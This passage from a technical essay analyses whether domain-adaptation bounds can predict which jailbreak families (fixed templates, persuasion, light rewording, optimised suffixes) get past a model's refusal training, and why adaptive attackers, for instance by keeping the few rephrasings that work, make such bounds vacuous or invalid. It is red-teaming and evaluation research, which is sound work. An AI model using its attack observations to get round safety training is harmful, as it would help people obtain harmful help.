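| C | 0.60 | Unwrapped requests | 0.48 |

Only family B is clearly farther from the training prompts than its control, so its persuasive wording must differ from them in some way that length and topic do not explain. For C, the intervals for the attack and the control overlap, and most of the distance comes from the list of requests. A's template is hardly farther from the source than a paragraph about gardening would be. But both distances are so close to the maximum of 2 that the measure can barely distinguish a dangerous template from a harmless one, so the small difference does not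 show that A is a weak attack.

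## Checking whether the bound is vacuous or invalid

The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues uses the estimated divergence to bound the model's error on each attack family. A bound is vacuous if it is 1 or more. It then holds for any model, because no error rate can exceed 1. A bound is invalid if it rests on a false assumption, in which case the model's error may exceed it. The bounds are uninformative for ranking if noise could easily reverse the order of the families. Any of these faults can occur without the others, so each needs its own test.

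Researchers have seldom run such tests. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 bounds and found that none of the papers presenting them had computed the value of a whole bound. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) adds that most of the field's assumptions cannot be tested in practice, and that few researchers test them even in controlled settings where testing might be possible.

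### Too few prompts

The easiest check needs no data at all. The theorem includes a sample-size term,

4√[(2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ)) / *m*′],

where the logarithms are natural. For linear classifiers on hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the VC dimension *d* is 4,097. With *m*′ = 10,000 prompts per side and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the calculation runs as follows:

1. 2*d* log(2*m*′) = 8,194 × log(20,000) = 8,194 × 9.9035 ≈ 81,149.
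2. log(2/δ) = log(40) ≈ 3.7.
3. The sum divided by 10,000 is about 8.115.
4. The square root of 8.115 is about 2.849, and four times that is about 11.4.

The bound is therefore more than 11 before the tester adds the source error, the divergence or λ. To bring the term down to 0.1, the square root has to be 0.025, so the fraction inside it has to be 0.000625. Ignoring the small log(40), this requires

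*m*′ = 8,194 × log(2*m*′) / 0.000625 ≈ 13.1 million × log(2*m*′).

Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 263 million prompts per side, for which log(2*m*′) is about 20.1. The three public safety sets used for Tülu 3 contain about 111,000 prompts altogether. The proof would justify a factor of 2 instead of 4, but this only lowers the term to 5.7 at 10,000 prompts, and reaching 0.1 would still take about 61 million.

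A simpler class needs fewer prompts. The table uses the printed factor of 4 and 95% confidence.

| Class | VC dimension | Term at 500 prompts per side | At 10,000 | At 1 million | Prompts per side for a term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on one fixed score | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 42,000 |
| Linear, 30 features | 31 | 3.7 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.5 million |
| Linear, 4,096 features | 4,097 | 42.6 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 263 million |

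With 10,000 prompts, the term stays below 1 for at most 30 features. The tester has to choose those features without looking at the samples used for the bound. Otherwise, the effective class is larger than the one whose VC dimension appears in the bound. Discarding the other features may also raise λ.

These figures are consistent with the narrow intervals in the earlier example, where 500 prompts per side gave a distance of 1.89 to 1.95 for the role-play template. That interval describes one trained classifier on prompts it had not seen, while the theorem's term has to cover every pair of classifiers in the class at once, including pairs that separate the two samples by luck.

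The divergence measured by chance can be large. In *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) estimated the divergence between two identical domains of handwritten digits, which should have been close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Linear classifiers gave 0.12, but a small neural network gave 0.88. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.04 and 0.38. If the permutation baseline is similarly large, the class is too flexible for the sample.

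Scoring the domain classifier on held-out prompts removes this inflation but may underestimate the divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson make the same objection to approximations for neural networks. So for hidden states, the full theorem gives a valid but vacuous bound, while the proxy A-distance gives a smaller number that isn't guaranteed to be a bound.

PAC-Bayesian bounds offer a partial way out. They replace the VC dimension with a penalty for how far the trained distribution over classifiers lies from a "prior" distribution chosen beforehand. In one version for a single domain, the average error is at most

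2 × (error on the sample) + 2(KL + log(1/δ))/*m*,

where *m* is the number of examples and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the prior. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a KL of 5,000 adds 1.0 to the bound and a KL of 50 adds about 0.01. Breitholtz and Johansson extended this approach to domain adaptation and tested four bounds on images of digits and X-rays. With ordinary priors, all four were vacuous. They then trained a network briefly on part of the data, used the result as the prior and computed the bounds on the rest, which made some of them tight.

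The tightest bound that they could fully estimate weights each source example by how much more likely it is under the target than under the source. This requires every target input to be possible in the source too, so the bound doesn't apply to prompts in unseen templates.

### Harmless markers and saturated distances

A bound can also be vacuous because of an irrelevant feature, even with unlimited data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red, then tested on photos where that pixel is yellow. Nobody seriously expects the network to fail, but a rule that ignores the pixel and a rule that swaps cats and dogs when the pixel is yellow fit the training photos equally well. The two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every test photo,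 so one irrelevant pixel can raise the discrepancy to its maximum.

A fixed phrase in a jailbreak template has the same effect. Consider two refusal policies that both handle every training prompt correctly. One complies with anything that contains the phrase, and the other refuses anything that contains it. They agree on every training prompt, since the phrase does not occur there, and disagree on every attack prompt. The HΔH-divergence is therefore 2, and half of it is 1, so the bound is vacuous whether or not the phrase affects the model. If the phrase shows up reliably along one direction in the hidden states, linear classifiers can express both policies by giving that direction a large positive or negative weight.

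Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, object that the discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, including ones that the learning algorithm might never consider. The localized discrepancy keeps only classifiers with low source error. This removes many pairs but not this pair, because both policies make no errors on the source, so the training data do not determine which is right. If a model ignores the phrase, it does so because of the kind of rule that training tends to produce, which the divergence does not measure.

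The placebo control can reveal the problem, as it did when a paragraph about gardening was nearly as far from the safety data as the role-play template.

Aaronson and colleagues propose a different condition. Suppose the correct rule and the learned rule each depend on at most *k* features, and the source and target match on the features that either rule uses. The source and target may differ arbitrarily on all the others. With enough training examples, there is a high probability that every such rule that fits the training data has low error on the target. This can hold even when total variation distance is at its maximum.

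The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses. If a model has learned to treat a phrase as permission to comply, that phrase is one of those features, so the match fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A phrase that neither rule uses does not affect the guarantee. The condition therefore separates dangerous markers from harmless ones, which the HΔH-divergence could not do.

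A second version of the result allows an imperfect match. On the features in use, any set of inputs that has at least probability ε under the target must have at least *r* times that probability under the source. The guarantee for a rule with the lowest training error is then

target error ≤ (lowest source error in the class + λ)/*r* + ε.

If the lowest source error is 0.02, λ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and *r* is 0.5, the limit is 0.15. If *r* is 0.05, the limit is 1.41, which is vacuous again.

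Aaronson and colleagues also used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, training on California and testing on Texas. Two models were both about 87.6% accurate on held-out Californians, but on Texans the one with about 102 active features was 86.8% accurate and the one with about 702 was 77.3% accurate. The sparser model transferred better here, but the researchers measured the shift one feature at a time, which they note does not verify their condition.

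Applying the idea to a language model requires knowing which features its refusals depend on. This is easier with a linear stand-in for the model, because each linear classifier depends on a single direction in the hidden states. The tester can compare source and attack prompts on two numbers, the stand-in's score and the score from a good classifier trained on labelled prompts of both kinds. This avoids saturation caused by irrelevant markers. The tester still needs as many prompts, because the VC dimension is still 4,097, and a good match for the stand-in does not guarantee one for the model.

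### Putting the three distances into the bound

The invented comparison used a source error of 0.02 and a λ of 0.05 for the lightly reworded requests. Suppose the same values apply to all three families.

| Family | Proxy distance | Half | With source error and λ | With the sample-size term for 500 prompts per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed template | 1.92 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 43.6 |
| B: persuasion | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 43.4 |
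| C: light rewording | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 42.9 |

The bounds in the last column are vacuous for every family, and they are also invalid because they use the proxy. Without the sample-size term, the bound for family A is still vacuous. The bounds for B and C fall below 1, but they carry no guarantee.

Even a valid bound of 0.87 for family B would not help a red-teamer. When half of the requests are harmful, the rate of wrongful compliance can be up to twice the total error. A bound on total error therefore limits compliance only if it is below 0.5, and a bound of 0.87 allows the model to comply with every harmful request. Family C's bound of 0.37 would limit compliance to 74% with one response per request, but with two responses the limit would be 100%.

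### What the impossibility results establish

The table assumes a value for λ because unlabelled prompts do not determine it. For example, the earlier cut-off rules might use an internal score on which training prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and exactly those above 0.5 are harmful. Prompts from a new family might be spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. If they are all harmful, a cut-off of 0.5 is always right and λ is 0. If they are all harmless, every cut-off makes mistakes and λ is 0.5. The labelled training prompts and the unlabelled new prompts are the same in both cases.

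A similar argument limits what any learner can do. If the attack prompts lie entirely outside the source data, there are two possible target problems that give these prompts opposite correct labels. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. Every prompt that classifier labels correctly in one problem is an error in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a result of this kind a support mismatch impossibility.

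Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three common assumptions: the unlabelled distributions are similar, some classifier does well on both, and the rule that assigns labels stays the same. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success for a learner without target labels. As Redko and colleagues state the theorems, there are cases where any such learner has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more, however many examples it receives. For jailbreaks, the third assumption is that a harmful request stays harmful in any wrapping, and it cannot make up for a large divergence or a large λ.

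One of the survey's examples shows that λ can be large even when the divergence is tiny. In a version about refusal, harmless source prompts and harmful attack prompts alternate along a single internal score. Any interval of scores contains nearly equal shares of both, so the divergence for cut-off rules is close to 0. But no cut-off rule can comply with the source prompts and refuse the attack prompts that lie between them, so λ is close to 1, and the best rule for the source complies with nearly every attack.

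This example also changes the share of harmful requests, from none in the source to all in the target, and this shift alone causes problems. If a representation makes two sets of prompts look identical, any classifier that uses it refuses the same share of each. When half of the source requests and all of the target requests are harmful, the classifier's error rates on the source and target must add up to at least 50%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves more generally that when the shares of the labels differ, aligning the features more closely makes the joint error worse.

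Even when source and target have the same share of each label, a representation can make them look identical and still lead to errors on the target. In an example from *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and target points fill the other two. Suppose the label is whether a point is in the upper half. If the representation keeps only the horizontal position, source and target look identical, but a classifier that labels left points "upper" and right points "lower" is always right on the source and always wrong on the target.

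Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that adaptation may require impractically many examples even under very favourable assumptions. In one of their theorems, the divergence is zero, every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and either "always refuse" or "always comply" is perfect on the target. The number of examples needed still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so the theorem requires nearly 10⁵⁰ examples for a target error of at most 10% with 90% confidence.

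Cortes and colleagues reply that these counterexamples are worst cases. They point out that in Ben-David and Urner's counterexample, the best classifier in the class is wrong on half of the source data, so nobody should expect it to transfer. Their reply is a good reason for optimism about spam or product reviews, and a safety-trained model's source error is usually far below one half. But the reply is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because an attacker searches for the prompts on which the model does worst.

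The results also apply to jailbreaks, but slightly differently, because the tester knows the target labels and can estimate λ from them but doesn't know how the model will respond. Two models could make the same decision on every source prompt and opposite decisions on every attack prompt. They would have the same source error and, if both belong to the class, the same divergence and λ. Their error rates on the attack would add up to 100%. Any valid bound computed from those quantities is the same for both models and must hold for the worse one, so it must be at least 0.5. If half of the requests are harmful, a bound that high doesn't rule out the model complying with all of them.

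A smaller bound is possible only if the class excludes such pairs or the calculation uses the model's decisions on attack prompts, as bounds for a single model do.

### When the attacker adapts

Ben-David and colleagues assume that each sample consists of independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their theorem holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it still applies if the tester picks the classifier after seeing the samples. It covers only the target distribution that supplied the sample, so the bound may not hold if that distribution later changes.

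A fixed template or text code meets this condition, but an optimised suffix does not, because the search keeps whatever works against one particular model. Suppose a tester collects suffixes by attacking an open model and uses them to compute a bound for a second model. An attacker who runs the search on the second model will get different suffixes, which the bound does not cover. Vicuna's suffixes failed almost completely on GPT-4o, which suggests that prompts collected on one model can badly misrepresent what a search on another would find.

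An attacker can invalidate a bound just by selecting prompts, without inventing a new kind. Suppose a model always gives the same response to a given prompt, and complies with 2% of the rephrasings of each harmful request. An attacker who tries 200 random rephrasings of a request has a 98% chance of finding one that works. The model's error is 2% on the full set of rephrasings but 100% on the ones the attacker keeps.

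If selection makes no prompt more than *w* times as likely as before, the new error is at most *w* times the old error. Here *w* is 50, so a 2% bound on the original family becomes a vacuous bound of 100%. Limiting the new error to 50% would require a bound of 1% or less on the original family. A search that reaches prompts outside that family has no finite *w*, so the old bound does not limit its success.

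To test whether the target distribution depends on the model, the tester can run the search against two models and train a classifier to identify which model each resulting prompt targeted. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on held-out searches, the distribution does depend on the model, and an estimate from one model should not be used for the other. Prompts from a single search also tend to be near-copies, which violates independence. Keeping one prompt per search makes the sample smaller but closer to independent.

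A tester can always freeze the collected prompts and apply the theorem to the process that produced them. The result is a valid statement about a past attack. Retraining the model can also make an estimate out of date, because new safety data change the source distribution.

### When a failed bound can still rank families

A vacuous bound may still rank families correctly. The sample-size term adds 42.6 to the bound for each of the three invented families, so their order stays A, B, C. Unequal samples would change that order. If A had 10,000 prompts and C had 500, the terms would be 11.4 and 42.6, which would put C far above A.

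An invalid bound can also rank jailbreak families correctly. If the proxy A-distance underestimates the divergence by a similar amount for every family, the order does not change. But valid bounds of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30 would limit the error on each family and hardly distinguish between them.

Saturation is more damaging to a ranking. Suppose the domain classifier's true error is 0.3% for one template and 0.5% for another, which gives distances of 1.988 and 1.980. With 1,000 held-out predictions for each, the expected number of mistakes is three for the first and five for the second. Chance will reverse the order about 19% of the time and produce a tie another 11% of the time. A ranking of ten templates this close together would be mostly noise.

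The tester can check how much noise affects the ranking by randomly splitting the underlying requests in half, computing every family's distance in each half, and correlating the two rankings. Repeating this over many random splits shows how stable the order is, and families whose order keeps changing should count as tied. A low correlation means that noise determines much of the order, and comparing it with attack results cannot make it reliable. A high correlation means only that the distances measure something consistently, which could be prompt length.

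## Bounding one model's error with a disagreement critic

A bound that covers every classifier in a class has to allow for pairs of classifiers that agree on all the training prompts and disagree on all the attack prompts. A bound on the error of a single classifier is less pessimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive one in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Their method, DIS², trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data. The better the critic does both on held-out data, the higher the bound.

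The disagreement critic method was designed for image classifiers, where the correct labels of the new images are unknown. Red-teamers usually know the correct labels and want to predict the model's decisions, so the method needs some changes before it can be applied to refusal.

### The lemma, the assumption and the theorem

The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers *h* and *g* is

Δ(*h*, *g*) = ε_T(*h*, *g*) − ε_S(*h*, *g*),

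or how much more often they disagree on the target than on the source. It is negative if they disagree less on the target, and exchanging *h* and *g* does not change it.

Let *y* be the correct labels. Rosenfeld and Garg's lemma is

ε_T(*h*) = ε_S(*h*) + Δ(*h*, *y*).

This follows at once from the definition, because a classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels. The lemma is an equality and contains no λ, but nobody can compute Δ(*h*, *y*) without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore put a trained critic *c* in place of *y* and assume that

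Δ(*h*, *y*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *c*).

If a classifier's error rises from 5% on the source to 30% on the target, the assumption holds when the critic reaches a discrepancy of at least 0.25. They argue that a fairly simple critic should be able to reach at least as large a discrepancy as the correct labels do, because they train the critic to disagree with *h* more on the target than on the source, and nobody chose the correct labels for that purpose. They use linear critics, and the class of critics need not contain the correct labelling rule.

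With *n*_S source examples and *n*_T target examples, the theorem states that, under this assumption and with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε̂_S(*h*) + Δ̂(*h*, *c*) + √[(*n*_S + 4*n*_T) log(1/δ) / (2*n*_S*n*_T)],

where hats mark values measured on the samples. The proof is short:

1. The lemma and the assumption together give ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ε_T(*h*, *c*) − ε_S(*h*, *c*).
2. Each source example adds 1, 0 or −1 to the count behind ε̂_S(*h*) − ε̂_S(*h*, *c*), and each target example adds 0 or 1 to the count behind ε̂_T(*h*, *c*).
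3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall below its expected value. The chance of a shortfall greater than *t* is at most exp[−2*t*²/(4/*n*_S + 1/*n*_T)]. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *t* gives the square-root term.

Step 3 works only on examples that were not used in training the critic. The sampling term then has to cover only one fixed critic, so the formula no longer includes the VC dimension.

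This assumption replaces both λ and the worst pair of classifiers from the earlier bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound. The λ in *ODD*'s more general version is zero if a harmful request stays harmful in any wrapping.

### Training the critic

A disagreement rate changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly and needs a smooth loss instead. On source examples, Rosenfeld and Garg use the ordinary classification loss, with the decision of *h* as the label. On target examples they use a disagreement loss,

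log[1 + exp(*s*_h − *s̄*)] / log 2,

where *s*_h is the critic's score for the option that *h* chose and *s̄* is its average score for the other options. The loss is small when the critic scores the chosen option well below the rest. With two options, it is the standard logistic loss with the label reversed. Training a critic for a yes-or-no decision is therefore plain logistic regression, in which the tester keeps the decisions of *h* on the source and flips them on the target.

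Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics from different starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. They also compare critics that take the network's learned features as input (these correspond to a language model's hidden states) with critics that take its logits (the final score for each class). Logits leave the critic less freedom, which lowers the bound.

Restricting the critic too much can make the bound invalid. When Rosenfeld and Garg kept only the few directions along which the features varied most, the critic could no longer disagree enough with the model on the target data, and many bounds fell below the true error. The problem was partly detectable during training, because a critic with too few features took much longer to agree with the model on the source data.

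### Results on images

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including photographs, satellite images and tumour tissue, and compared it with estimators that use a classifier's confidence. The simplest takes average confidence as the predicted accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced another, average thresholded confidence, which uses source examples to find a confidence cut-off. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of source examples, the cut-off is the confidence that 10% of source examples fall below. If 35% of target examples fall below that cut-off, the predicted target error is 35%.

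The table covers classifiers whose training did not penalise differences between source and target features. "Held" means the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Held | Average gap between predicted and true error | Average shortfall when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 0.067 | 0.084 |
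| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 0.069 | 0.085 |
| DIS², critic on features | 100% | 0.281 | none |
| DIS², critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 0.072 |

The confidence-based estimates came closer to the true error on average but usually underestimated it, and by more as the true error rose. This makes them poorly suited to predicting jailbreaks, where the most successful attacks matter most. Raising all the thresholded estimates by a fixed amount, learned from the other datasets, brought coverage to 94.4% with the same average gap as DIS². But when an adjusted estimate still fell below the true error, it did so by almost nine percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for DIS².

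Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator of this kind can work for every shift. Even someone who knew the labelled source and unlabelled target distributions completely could not determine a classifier's target accuracy without a further assumption that fixes the target labels. In their example, the same data are consistent with two kinds of shift, and the classifier's error differs between them.

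DIS² also needs an assumption, but testers can sometimes confirm it afterwards. If the measured target error is far enough below the bound, the assumption must have held, unless the sample was very unlikely. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error, Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed it for 55.7% of the shifts with at least 500 target examples when the critic used features, and for 25.7% when it used logits. The test was inconclusive for the remaining shifts.

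*ODD* reproduced these results closely and then tightened the bound. Where source and target overlap, the original objective pushes the critic to agree and disagree on the same kind of example. *ODD* trains a domain classifier and uses it to give less weight to disagreement on target examples that look like source examples. This cut the average gap from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. *ODD* also reported good results on one text dataset, where the task was to label online comments as toxic or not.

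The change would make little difference for an unseen jailbreak template, because the source and target examples hardly overlap. It would matter more for light rewording, but it assumes that the classifier does no worse on target examples in the overlap than on source examples there. An attacker who searches ordinary-looking prompts for ones that work would break that assumption.

### Two options or more

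The bound is too low if training does not find the critic with the largest discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither Rosenfeld and Garg's loss nor one from another group is Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. Training with either loss can therefore lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted class of critics.

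To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with *h* wherever an input is more likely under the target than under the source. With *K* classes, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss instead agrees once the source probability exceeds *K*/(2*K* − 2) times the target probability. For ten classes this factor is 0.56, so the critic wrongly agrees on inputs whose source probability is between 0.56 and 1 times their target probability. The corrected loss is −log(1 − *p*_h), where *p*_h is the probability the critic gives to the class *h* chose. In a repeat of the image experiments, this loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 cases.

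With two classes the factor is 1, so there is no faulty range and all three losses are equivalent. The original loss is therefore sound for a refuse-or-comply decision. If a tester counts a safe outline as a third outcome, the factor is 0.75 and the tester should use the corrected loss. For prompts that never occur in the source, however, the ideal critic disagrees on the same prompts with either loss.

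### Exchanging the labels and the model

*ODD* leaves language models to future work, and the application to refusal that follows is a new derivation which has no experimental support yet.

Like other bounds for a fixed model, DIS² requires the model's decisions on the target data, which are what a red-teamer wants to predict. Substituting a classifier that imitates the model does not help, because with known labels the red-teamer can measure the classifier's error directly, without a bound.

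The discrepancy is symmetric, however, so the labels and the model can change places. Let *m* be the safety-trained model. The lemma still gives ε_T(*m*) = ε_S(*m*) + Δ(*m*, *y*), but the tester now knows *y* on both samples and lacks *m* on the target. The critic should therefore replace the model. The tester trains *c* to make the right decision on source prompts and the wrong one on attack prompts, and assumes that Δ(*m*, *y*) ≤ Δ(*c*, *y*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

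ε_T(*m*) ≤ ε̂_S(*m*) + [ε̂_T(*c*) − ε̂_S(*c*)] + √[(*n*_S + 4*n*_T) log(1/δ) / (2*n*_S*n*_T)].

The proof is the same with the roles exchanged. The critic is now an imaginary refusal policy that does well on the training prompts and as badly as possible on the attack. The calculation uses the model's decisions only on source prompts. It resembles the procedure for estimating λ, except that the tester reverses the attack prompts' labels before training.

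The original assumption is that the correct labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels would be, whereas the exchanged version assumes that the attack raises the model's error by no more than it raises the critic's. The best critic satisfies this second assumption automatically if the model is itself one of the candidate critics.

### A critic on hidden states

A fixed template can make the obvious critic class, linear classifiers on hidden states, useless. If one direction in the hidden states marks the template, a linear critic can use it to label every attack prompt "comply" without changing any decision on the source.

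If all the requests are harmful, this critic is wrong on every attack prompt, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If half of them are harmless, complying with everything is wrong half of the time, so the discrepancy is at least 0.5. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate their method with a similar picture, in which a line separates source from target perfectly. A bound based on the HΔH-divergence is vacuous there, while the best critic reaches a discrepancy of only about 0.5. That improvement is useful for an image classifier but not for a red-teamer, because a 50% limit on total error still allows the model to comply with every harmful request.

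Including harmless requests in the sample therefore does not solve the problem, and a harmless template gives the same result as a dangerous one.

### A critic on the refusal score

A narrower critic takes as input one number per prompt, the refusal score of a linear stand-in classifier trained on the model's hidden states. It can only choose a cut-off and refuse on one side of it, so if a template doesn't change a prompt's score, the critic can't distinguish the prompt with the template from the prompt without it.

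For example, suppose harmless source prompts score evenly between 0 and 0.4, harmful source prompts score evenly between 0.6 and 1, and the model refuses above 0.5. Half of the requests are harmful. An attack family leaves the harmless scores unchanged but spreads the harmful scores evenly from 0.5 to 1. The most damaging cut-off is 0.6, which still classifies every source prompt correctly but complies with the attack prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. These are 20% of the harmful requests and 10% of all requests, so the discrepancy is 0.10. A higher cut-off would add errors faster on the source than on the target.

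If the harmful scores in another family are spread from 0.3 to 0.8, the same cut-off complies with 60% of the harmful requests and the discrepancy is 0.30. The model itself complies with none of the harmful requests in the first family and 40% in the second, so this time the critic ranks the two families correctly.

The two critics can also produce opposite rankings. In the invented figures below, half the requests are harmful, the model's source error is 0.02 and the sampling term is 0.06. The last two columns show the limit on wrongful compliance, which is twice the bound on total error.

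| Family | Discrepancy, hidden states | Discrepancy, refusal score | Compliance limit, hidden states | Compliance limit, refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed template | 0.52 | 0.03 | none | 22% |
| B: persuasion | 0.50 | 0.18 | none | 52% |
| C: light rewording | 0.30 | 0.25 | 76% | 66% |

The hidden-state critic puts A first and C last, mostly because templates are easy to recognise. The refusal-score critic reverses the order. Its ranking is more plausible, but it relies on the stronger assumption that the score captures whatever makes the model comply. If the model's response depends on some other feature of the prompt, the model can do much worse than any cut-off on the score.

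The tester could use the model's probability of opening with a refusal as the score. This would track the decision more closely, but it would also reveal most of the outcome that the bound is supposed to predict.

### How many prompts the bound needs

The sampling term is far smaller than the one in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, which was 11.4 for linear classifiers on 4,096 features with 10,000 prompts per side. For 2,000 held-out prompts from each side at 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is log 20, or about 3.00, and the term is

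√[(2,000 + 8,000) × 3.00 / (2 × 2,000 × 2,000)] ≈ 0.06.

With 2,000 source prompts and only 50 attack prompts, it is

√[(2,000 + 200) × 3.00 / (2 × 2,000 × 50)] ≈ 0.18.

With only 50 attack prompts, more source prompts would hardly help, because even an unlimited supply would leave the term at 0.17. When half of the requests are harmful, the term raises the limit on compliance by twice its value, or 12 percentage points with 2,000 attack prompts and 36 with 50. Training the critic requires additional prompts beyond these. For the bounds on ten families to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a δ of 0.005, which raises the term to 0.08 with 2,000 attack prompts and 0.24 with 50.

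A critic may still be useful as an alarm when there are too few prompts for a bound, though the alarm gives no limit on the error. Marchant and colleagues tested this on medical records of heart disease with five levels of severity. They trained a critic and checked whether it disagreed with the original classifier unusually often. With the corrected loss, a shifted sample looked more suspicious than an unshifted one about 91% of the time when each sample had 10 records, and 98% of the time when each had 20.

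### Attacks chosen against the model

Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by saying that neither the target distribution nor the correct labels are chosen to defeat the classifier. But jailbreaks are chosen to defeat the model, since attackers keep the prompts on which it fails.

Marchant and colleagues tested the original form of the bound under this kind of pressure. They took image classifiers for 17 pairs of source and target and altered none, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images, changing any colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. They designed each alteration to increase the classifier's error while keeping the critic in agreement with it.

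As the share of attacked images grew, the bound fell below the true error more often. With a quarter of the images attacked, it was invalid for six of the 17 pairs under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and for two under the corrected loss. On one object-recognition dataset, attacking half of the images raised the true error from 64.8% to 81.2%, while the corrected bound fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. The overall trend is clear, but Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once per pair and warn against reading much into any single result.

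The experiments did not include the one dataset with two classes, because the losses do not differ there, so the results do not show how often the bound would fail for a yes-or-no decision. The attacks also targeted both the classifier and the bound, and a jailbreaker would have no reason to target the bound.

Selection alone can break the exchanged version, as in the earlier case of an attacker who keeps only the 2% of rephrasings that work. If the refusal score does not reflect why these rephrasings work, their scores look like those of the others. The critic then finds the same discrepancy as before and the bound does not change, although the model complies with every prompt the attacker kept. If the score did reflect why they work, the selected prompts would have unusual scores, which the critic could exploit.

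### Representations trained to hide the difference

The assumption is also unsafe when developers have trained a representation to make source and target look alike. In the image tests, coverage of the logit version fell from 98.9% to 75.0% for classifiers trained this way, a drop Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. If a classifier and its critic have a discrepancy of Δ, one can tell source images from target images with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2 by checking whether the two disagree. A discrepancy of 0.6 gives 80% accuracy. Training that makes the two domains hard to separate therefore keeps the discrepancy small, even if the classifier's error stays high.

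*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* introduced a close parallel for language models, activation consistency training, which adjusts a model so that its hidden states on a wrapped prompt match the original model's hidden states on the plain request. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states, averaged over all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies a similar loss to models that reason before answering.

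The last token of a prompt is normally one of those shared tokens, and testers usually read the hidden states there. After activation training, a critic may find almost no difference between plain and wrapped requests at that position, and the bound will be low. The low value is correct if the model has learned to ignore the wrapping. But the model can still use the wrapping's own tokens when it writes its response, and the training does not force their hidden states to match anything. In the original experiments, activation training reduced jailbreaks less than training the model's responses directly.

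A tester who knows that a developer used this method could train a second critic on hidden states from the wrapping's tokens. That critic would probably detect any fixed template immediately, which would make the bound vacuous again.

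## Does distance from the training data predict which attacks succeed?

A bound can be vacuous or invalid and still rank attack families correctly, as long as families farther from the training data succeed more often. A direct test would measure each family's distance from one model's safety data, run the attacks, and compare the ranking by distance with the ranking by success rate. Most existing studies do only part of this. Some compare distance with error on tasks unrelated to safety, and others compare the success of many attacks without measuring distance.

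### Ordinary language tasks

The oldest evidence is also the least direct, because these studies didn't test attacks. Kashyap and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection of text, tested it on others, and correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of the distance between the collections. The table shows five of these measures.

| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named-entity recognition | Sentiment analysis |
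|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.5 means distance accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the drop. Changing the kernel more than doubled MMD's correlation on named-entity recognition, so an arbitrary setting can determine whether distance looks useful.

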